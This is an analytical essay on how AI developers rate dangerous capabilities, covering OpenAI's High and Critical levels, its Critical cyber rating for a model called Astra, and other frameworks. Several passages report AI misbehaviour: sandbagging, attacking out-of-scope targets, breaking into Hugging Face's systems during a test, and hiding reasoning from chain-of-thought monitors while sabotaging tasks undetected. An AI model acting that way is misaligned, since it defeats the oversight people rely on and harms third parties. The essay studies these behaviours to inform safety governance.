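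Dropping the lower levels is reasonable, since a level that changes nobody's behaviour has little practical use. But those levels gave outsiders a rough way to follow a model's progress towards the dangerous end of the scale. Outsiders can still follow the trend through the test results OpenAI publishes with its major releases, though this takes more work.

The levels apply only to capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and caused $5 billion in damage would fall well below both thresholds. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms with other safety measures, and that it set the thresholds high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

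The company tracks a capability under the framework if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, as defined above.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
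- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI now tracks three categories. Persuasion, a category in 2023, did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI now handles it through its usage rules. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

| Category | High | Critical |
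| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
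| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer working for each of them | Fully automates AI research |

In general terms, High means that a model significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens an unprecedented one. The two levels differ in kind, not just in degree.

The biological threshold uses a fixed comparison with 2021, so it does not shift as other tools improve, unlike the levels on Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale. However, the comparison gets harder to make each year, because assessors have to judge what a novice could have done without tools that everybody now uses.

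### What each level requires, and who decides

A model rated High in any of the three categories needs strong security controls, mainly to prevent theft. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. For cybersecurity, it needs those safeguards and, for large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm by its own actions without a malicious user. For self-improvement, the framework's table lists only the security controls.

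At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, check what those scores mean. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The group uses "holistic judgment" as well as the scores, so a model can score above the preset mark without being judged to have reached the threshold.

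The safeguards required at a given level can also change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Knowing a model's level is therefore not enough to know which safeguards OpenAI currently requires for it.

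### The cybersecurity wording, phrase by phrase

A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". An attacker may need to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, move through the victim's network unnoticed and turn the stolen data into money. A model that writes the exploit code removes one bottleneck, but the attacker may still lack people who can launder the money. Assessors have to decide whether removing one bottleneck is enough for a High rating, and how much easier a step has to become before its bottleneck counts as removed.

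Under the framework, a model reaches the level if it can automate attacks "end-to-end" against "reasonably hardened targets", or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A company that installs its updates promptly might count as reasonably hardened, or it might also need a team that monitors its network at night. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that no real attacker would bother to exploit. The framework specifies no success rate for either criterion, so assessors also have to decide whether a model that completes such an attack once in 50 attempts reaches the level.

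The Critical threshold is worded more technically but leaves just as much open to interpretation. It concerns zero-day exploits, which attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about.

| Phrase | What assessors have to decide |
| --- | --- |
| "tool-augmented" | Which tools to give the model, and how much effort to spend on improving them |
| "functional" | Whether an exploit has to work reliably or only once, and on which versions of the software |
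| "of all severity levels" | Whether the model must find minor flaws too, or only show that it can find the worst |
| "many" | Whether three systems are enough, or thirty |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only something like the controls of a power station |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may choose the target, restart a stuck run or check the result |

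A model can also reach Critical if it devises and carries out novel strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal. "Novel" is hard to apply because most attacks combine known techniques, and experts may disagree about when a new combination becomes a new strategy.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the company's first Critical rating, which it gave to a model called Astra under this wording. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tests that ask a model to write exploits for known flaws. This score didn't establish whether Astra met the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and OpenAI was worried that the tests had contaminated the model's training data. The company then built a new version of the tests from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.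 Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so it discovered and used two zero-day (previously unknown) flaws.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

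This is good evidence for "functional" and "zero-day". It is weaker evidence for "many", since the published examples cover browser software and one operating system, though OpenAI may have tested more than it described. In summarizing the threshold, OpenAI also describes Astra as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". That condition is easier to meet than "without human intervention", because a model could meet it even if a person guided every tenth step.

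A large number of flaws doesn't settle the matter either, as a later model shows. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These flaws are in just two systems, and because researchers took part in the work, the counts don't show how much the model could have done alone.

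None of this suggests that the Critical ratings were wrong. A model that can break into a modern browser through unknown flaws is dangerous, and OpenAI chose the reading that gave it more duties. The concern is that the same wording also allows a narrower reading, which the company might prefer in a future case.

### "Cannot rule out" as a rule for uncertain cases

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks before that rating, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Although OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra had reached that level, it tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training.

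OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has generally treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Anyone arguing for the lower level therefore has to show that the model has not crossed the threshold.

The rule suits the tests developers have, because many of them check for skills that a dangerous model would need but a harmless one might also have. A model that can't fix a simple fault in a laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that can fix the fault may or may not be able to. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

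Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has reached a threshold. They give it a test that 95% of models above the threshold and 30% of models below it would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to just under 2%, and the experts might reasonably rule that out. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 44%. The model is still more likely than not to be below the threshold, but the rule treats it as above.

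That makes sense if a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. But it means that a model that has almost certainly reached a threshold gets the same label and treatment as one with a 44% chance of having done so. The governance framework also doesn't specify how small the chance must be before OpenAI counts a level as ruled out. The failed test in the example would be enough if the cutoff were 5%, but not if it were 1%.

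Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the corresponding threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models.

As models improve, they pass more of the tests that developers once used to rule out danger, and a test that every new model passes can no longer do that. Low scores are also less reassuring if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find ways to overcome sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. It also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on that ability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out.

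The rule depends on whose doubts count. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thought the model probably didn't deserve Critical in biology but was "not so confident" of this, partly because of sandbagging. If every outside observer's doubts counted, that would be enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI evidently either judged that it could rule out Critical or applied the rule less strictly to biology and chemistry than to cybersecurity.

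### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. The reasons given included the doubts about Astra and an incident in July in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

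According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the document OpenAI is rewriting mostly dates back to 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Better level definitions alone wouldn't have prevented that, since a framework that triggers safeguards at a given capability fails if the developer doesn't notice the capability in time.

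The new version doesn't seem to have appeared. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in late September OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The models OpenAI released that month still carried High and Critical ratings. The April 2025 text therefore remains the published source for both levels, though many of the practices around them have changed.

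OpenAI developed its first Critical model before publishing the promised update. It described the model's safeguards in a series of posts and could argue that this met the requirement to specify them before continuing development. But a standard written for one model after that model exists constrains a company less than one published beforehand.

### Levels that mention harm

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" as points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. DeepMind tests for them with early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a level, giving the company time to respond. When a model reaches one, the company has to prepare security measures and a case for why it can deploy the model safely, which an internal governance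 body reviews.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped a similar category, persuasion, five months earlier, so the two companies disagreed about whether this kind of capability belonged in a framework for severe harm.

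The 2025 version also includes harm in its definitions. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Taken literally, this definition requires an estimate of risk, since expected harm depends on how many attackers use the model and how often they succeed. It gives assessors a better reason for where they draw the line than "reasonably hardened" does, but it is harder to test, and DeepMind's evaluations still mostly measure what the model can do.

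Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, began with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended large company, and worked out scenarios that could lead to them. A model was Moderate if it gave no significant help with any scenario, and High if it gave significant help but not enough to carry one out. It was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta couldn't reduce that risk in the planned deployment. Meta would hold back a High model until safeguards reduced its risk to Moderate, and would stop developing a Critical one.

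Meta's levels were closer to ratings of risk than OpenAI's were, because safeguards could change them. The word "uniquely" also made a model's level depend on what other companies had released. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model might no longer enable it uniquely, although it would be just as capable. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the risks it covers.

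### Tiers for public bodies

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must define their own "systemic risk tiers" for the main risks. These tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, although developers may add other information such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

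OpenAI's governance framework includes its response to the Code and is also its framework under a Californian law. It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Tier 1 for cyber offence covers help that is no better than public resources, or help with attacks that use known methods. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

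The governance framework calls these risk tiers, but it describes capabilities. In cyber offence, Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical almost exactly. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons. Yet the two documents define serious harm very differently. The governance framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

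If OpenAI had derived each capability threshold from the harm it wanted to prevent, the lower bar for harm should have led to a lower threshold, since a model that could help kill 100 people might not be able to help kill thousands. The shared wording suggests that the thresholds mark recognisable steps in ability, which OpenAI then attached to each document's definition of harm.

Astra meets the Critical cyber threshold, which has nearly the same wording as Tier 3, the top tier. If Astra is also in Tier 3, OpenAI will need to add a fourth tier, because the Code requires that one tier remain unreached.

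China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance rather than law. It grades risk from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The same model could therefore get a low grade in a translation app and a much higher one in the control room of a power grid. Under OpenAI's framework, its capability level would be the same in both places.

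### Why developers rate capability, and what critics object to

Developers can measure a model's capabilities before release, but its risk depends on what other people do with it afterwards. OpenAI notes that past deployments provide important information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for safeguards before it has ever happened.

Capability levels also give a company time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal decision. A threshold based only on the risk that remains after safeguards would give less warning, because a model with good safeguards would look safe until they failed.

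Another reason is that the same skills are useful for good purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them, and OpenAI says that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A company can acknowledge that a model is Critical, restrict who may use its most dangerous skills, and let everyone use the rest.

Critics mostly accept that capability is worth tracking but object that the frameworks commit developers to too little. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for misaligned models. It complained that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has little force if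 the company making it also decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI defines its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and makes the final decision. It may ask outside experts for their opinions, but their evidence goes to the same internal group. When a threshold's wording is vague, an outsider who thinks a model has crossed it can't show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

Developers can reply that precise thresholds go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have reached it by exploiting known flaws, on tests it may have seen during training. A numerical threshold can also give a company a target to stay just under, as fixed limits on the risk priority number did for car makers.

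A threshold that includes a number can still require judgement. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the most exact in its framework. One way to meet it is to produce a generation of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a generation and whether two steps are equivalent.

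A company could keep the flexible wording and still commit itself further by publishing, before it tests a model, how it will interpret words such as "many", which systems it will test and what success rate will count. If it changed any of this after seeing the results, readers could at least see the change. OpenAI already chooses indicative scores in advance for its automated tests, so this would extend an existing practice.

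### The schemes compared

In this table, Meta's row describes the 2025 framework, since replaced.

| Scheme | What it rates | Levels | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability, with separate standards for safeguards and reports on remaining risk | Separate thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic's leadership | Safeguards, and a published argument about the remaining risk |
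| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability | High and Critical | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Mainly capability, under the name of risk | Tiers 1 to 3; none yet for manipulation | OpenAI, with oversight by company boards | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
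| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Capability, partly defined by expected harm | One or more critical levels for each kind of risk | An internal governance body | Security measures, and a safety case before deployment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Contribution to a catastrophe, taking safeguards into account | Moderate, High and Critical | Meta's leadership | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: stop development |
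| EU Code of Practice | Capability; other measures optional | Each developer defines its own | The developer, under EU supervision | The developer must justify accepting the risk |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Risk, from use, intelligence and scale | From low to extremely serious | Depends on the rules for each sector | Guidance on precautions suited to the grade |

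## Whether levels show that safeguards have reduced a risk

A water company has a thousand pumps, and each has a serious leak an average of 0.09 times a year. New seals cut that frequency to 0.011, about an eightfold reduction. On a matrix with tenfold likelihood bands, the rating stays the same because both figures lie between 0.01 and 0.1. The next year, a longer maintenance checklist cuts the frequency by 18%, to 0.009, and the rating falls because the frequency is now below 0.01.

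The seals prevent 79 leaks a year and the checklist prevents two, but only the checklist changes the rating. If a company judges managers by these ratings, they do best to look for hazards just above a border and push them just below it. They then have little reason to reduce those hazards further, since the checklist's hazard, for example, would need another ninefold cut to cross the next border. People already favour repairs that change a colour (the boundary-crossing effect), and a target based on ratings gives them an official reason to do so. Managers can also change a rating by revising an estimate from 0.011 to 0.009, which is much easier than improving a thousand pumps.

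The company could hardly verify the change that moved the rating, because a drop from eleven leaks one year to nine the next could easily be luck. It would need about 20 years of records before the checklist and 20 years after it for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. One year of records before the seals and one year after would be more than enough to meet the same standard.

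These figures are deliberately close to the borders, and most reductions produce less misleading ratings. If hazards are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a reduction crosses a border between tenfold bands is the base-10 logarithm of the reduction factor. Halving the frequency then changes the rating 30% of the time, an eightfold cut about 90% of the time, and an 18% cut about 9% of the time. Across a few hundred hazards, the share of ratings that fell would be a rough guide to how much the safeguards had achieved. Whether a single hazard's rating fell is a poor guide, and a developer deciding whether to release an AI model usually has only a few hazards to consider.

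### One improvement, three levels

A rating may also not fall when a safeguard reduces a risk, because the rating describes something else. Suppose a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus improves its airflow and puts its staff in air-supplied suits. The safety officer lowers the rating for the residual risk of infection from High to Medium. The virus stays in the same risk group because it is the same virus. The laboratory's biosafety level rises from 3 to 4 because that level describes the containment measures.

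Only the level of residual risk is supposed to fall when safeguards work. It falls only if somebody reassesses the risk and the reduction is large enough to move it into a lower level. If a filter later fails and nobody notices, a risk rated Medium will keep that rating even though it has increased.

A capability level for an AI model is like the virus's risk group. Restricting who may use the model or blocking dangerous answers doesn't change what the model can do, so even excellent safeguards of this kind don't change its level. Changing the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data, can lower the level and is more like weakening the virus.

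A higher level of protection means more safeguards, but people may have added them because the danger grew. A laboratory that moves up to level 4 to handle a more dangerous virus could end up with more or less risk than before.

### Why OpenAI stopped scoring models twice

OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned a model one risk level before mitigation and another after it. A model might be High before and Medium after, and the second level determined whether the company could release it. In principle, the second level measured residual risk, and the difference between the two showed how much the safeguards had reduced the risk.

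But the second score is hard to measure. If testers ask a model how to make a weapon, train it to refuse, and ask again, its score will fall. The model now refuses the testers' questions, but an attacker with a good jailbreak may still get all the information it gave before. The lower score is evidence of lower risk only if, in the second round, the testers try as hard to get around the refusals as real attackers would.

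Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI measures capability by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract. By design, the resulting level doesn't fall when refusals improve. According to the framework's change log, the aim is to clarify the relationship among capabilities, risks and safeguards. The framework also dropped the Low and Medium levels, so a High model with safeguards has no lower level to move to.

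This arrangement is better in one respect. Under the old rule, OpenAI could release a model rated High only by concluding that safeguards had reduced its risk to Medium, which gave it a commercial reason to lower the score. Now it can leave the capability rating at High and argue separately that the safeguards are good enough.

That argument goes into a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's staff first list the ways the model could lead to severe harm in the planned release and match each one with safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and a score it should reach. The report gives the results, an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations. A separate Capabilities Report, which OpenAI describes as the new name for its scorecard, covers what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and may recommend release, ask for more tests, or find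 the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

The residual risk has no scale of its own, and the group decides only whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The verdict therefore stays the same when safeguards improve from just adequate to excellent, even though it changes when they improve from slightly inadequate to just adequate. Outsiders can learn more from the evidence OpenAI publishes about its safeguards, though the company may summarise or redact it.

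Journalists still treat the levels as levels of risk. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing models it judged to be "high risk", although High by then described only a model's capability.

### GPT-6 Astra, Critical and released

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The rating concerned what Astra could do with the right tools and access, and most customers didn't get that access. The release therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was reckless or that the rating was meaningless, though it can look that way when Critical is called a "threat level", as it was in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

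According to Android Central, users at launch could ask Astra to do defensive tasks, such as checking the security of code, but not to create exploits. Only a small group of testers could use the advanced functions, and trusted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits also prevented some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own flaws.

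None of this could change the rating. Astra will still be rated Critical if the company gives thousands more people access to the advanced functions, although the remaining risk would probably rise. The public could learn from the rating that Astra needed strong safeguards. Its information about the remaining risk came from OpenAI's separate judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, and from the test results behind that judgement.

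OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

How much safer that makes the model depends on how often attackers can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time with Astra and over 99% of the time with Sol. The almost fivefold advantage would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers that block harmful exchanges and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra improved on earlier models in a tougher test, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a given number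 of attacks.

According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. If the 59% came from such prompts, the gap between Sol and Astra partly reflects the choice of test. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

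OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm without a malicious user. In simulations of a difficult hacking test, it planted targets outside the assigned task to see whether the model would attack them as a shortcut. Sol tried in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but its true rate could still be above zero. If there had been 100 tests, for example, the result would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

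One safeguard had become weaker. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. However, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

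Whether Astra posed more risk than Sol after safeguards is therefore an open question. Suppose attackers got through one-fifth as often but could do three times as much harm. The expected loss from misuse would fall by 40%. If they could do ten times as much harm, it would double. The level would be Critical in both cases, and OpenAI published evidence about how often attackers get through but nothing that establishes how much more harm they could do.

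OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. The outcome of that judgement cannot be predicted from a model's cyber rating alone.

### "Very low" and "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk remaining after safeguards as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Such a rating can change in response to safeguards, and in this case it went up.

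Neither word is a probability. In its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It supported the phrase with arguments about the model's goals, its limited abilities and the monitoring around it, but gave no numerical range. In April 2026 it called the risk from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for previous models. The label stayed the same even though Anthropic judged that the risk had risen. This is another example of range compression, though Anthropic at least stated the comparison in words.

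A rating could rise from "very low" to "low" for several reasons. The newer model might be better at getting round its safeguards, more people might be using it with fewer restrictions, or the assessors might have become more cautious. The evidence might also have become weaker. If a model learns to recognise tests, or its written reasoning becomes less informative, assessors have less reason for confidence even if the model behaves as well as the old one. They should then raise the rating, because a risk assessment has to rest on what they know, but the safeguards may be no worse.

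Readers cannot tell from the two words which of these causes applies, but Anthropic could find out by reassessing Opus 5 with the evidence and standards it used for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5 also came out as "low", the change was in the assessment, and if it was still "very low", the change was in the newer model or its use. A probability range for each word, even a wide one, would also help readers tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times.

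Anthropic could make such a comparison in the Risk Reports it publishes under its current policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company publishes a full report every three to six months and describes what has changed when it releases a new model in between. The reports are supposed to cover the overall risk, including risk that adds little to what other companies' models already pose. Thezvi doubts that the reports will constrain anything, because Anthropic promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The same objection applies to choosing between "very low" and "low" when no boundary between them has been published.

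### An alert that stayed at yellow

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, US President George W. Bush established a public scale of this kind, the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five colours for the risk of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials started at yellow and raised the national level to orange five times by the end of 2003. They returned it to yellow each time, but never lowered it to blue or green. The level for air travel went up in August 2006, when British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners, and stayed at orange or above until the government abolished the system in 2011.

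Over the same period, the government strengthened cockpit doors, screened checked luggage for explosives and greatly expanded its intelligence work. None of this had a lasting effect on the colour level. Perhaps the safeguards did little, or the threat grew about as fast as the protection did. Officials also had a personal reason not to go below yellow, because they would take the blame if an attack followed but face almost no consequences for staying at yellow unnecessarily.

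The system had a deeper problem. Each colour was supposed both to describe the risk and to prompt protective measures, so a single level could not show that a measure had worked and also keep it in place. Suppose orange brings extra guards to airports, and the guards reduce the risk to what yellow describes. If officials then lower the level to yellow, the extra guards leave and the risk rises again. If they keep it at orange, the colour overstates the remaining risk.

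The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, dropped the colours and issued alerts about particular threats. Each alert had an expiry date and ended unless officials extended it. This removed much of the incentive to leave a warning in place, although the end of an alert is still weak evidence of which safeguard worked.

### Estimates with and without safeguards

Estimating the same probability with and without a safeguard expresses its effect more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

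| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the yearly chance |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI models match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The models in the last two rows have the same ability, so a capability level would be the same for both, but the estimated risk is nearly four times as high without the safeguards. The safeguards reduce the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points, or about nine-tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would save at least 1,100 lives a year in expectation, which somebody could compare with their cost.

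These are opinions about an event that has never happened in this form, so nobody can check them against a record of cases. The median also doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. Their forecasts on a related question were poor, since most expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, while testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The 0.4% is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much an AI developer's own part contributes. Readers can still see what the experts assumed and dispute the size of the effect, and quantitative risk models make this easier by breaking an estimate into steps.

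Developers can also measure how much it costs to defeat a safeguard. In July 2026, finding a widely reusable jailbreak cost about $58 for one leading model. A search found none for two others, which put the cost above $14,200. This cost would rise as a safeguard improved, even if the model's capability level stayed the same.

### A threshold as a trigger

The developers' best reply is that a capability threshold is meant to make a company act, such as by adding security or delaying a release, and not to measure progress in reducing a risk. Likewise, nobody faults a fire alarm for not showing how much of the fire is out.

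Astra's case partly supports this. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had settled the rating, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it expanded safeguards and outside testing as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

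The threshold was not OpenAI's only reason for acting, though. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for urgency, and a company might well have paused after such an incident without any framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. Astra's capability had not fallen in the meantime, so the company needed some other basis for deciding that it was safe to continue.

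That reply is limited because a trigger determines only when to start adding protection, and the company also has to decide when there is enough. OpenAI's proposal for the whole industry has the same structure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Even with precise thresholds, the scheme could fail if nobody had a good test of whether safeguards were sufficient.

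OpenAI wants to fill this gap with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise combines its capability levels with explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. Those safeguards may already have prevented a good deal of harm by the time the model crosses the threshold, without any change in its level.

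## Comparing and combining different hazards

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. These ratings don't show that the cyber danger is greater, because each scale only ranks models on one kind of ability. They therefore don't give a manager with money for one more safety team grounds for assigning it to cybersecurity.

### When one High equals another

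Suppose OpenAI kept its definitions but renamed the two cyber levels from High and Critical to Critical and Extreme. Comparisons between models' cyber abilities would stay the same. But a model previously rated High for both cyber and biology would now be Critical for cyber and High for biology, so its cyber abilities would look like the bigger problem. If people can relabel each scale independently, comparing labels across the scales is meaningless.

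Comparing risk levels across hazards requires an anchor, a quantity that both scales measure, such as deaths or money. Suppose a government calls a hazard High if it kills 10 to 100 people in an average year and Medium if it kills 1 to 10. If floods and train crashes are both High, their average yearly deaths differ by at most a factor of ten. If one is High and the other Medium, the High one is worse. If officials renamed the levels for floods alone, the two scales would no longer share a definition.

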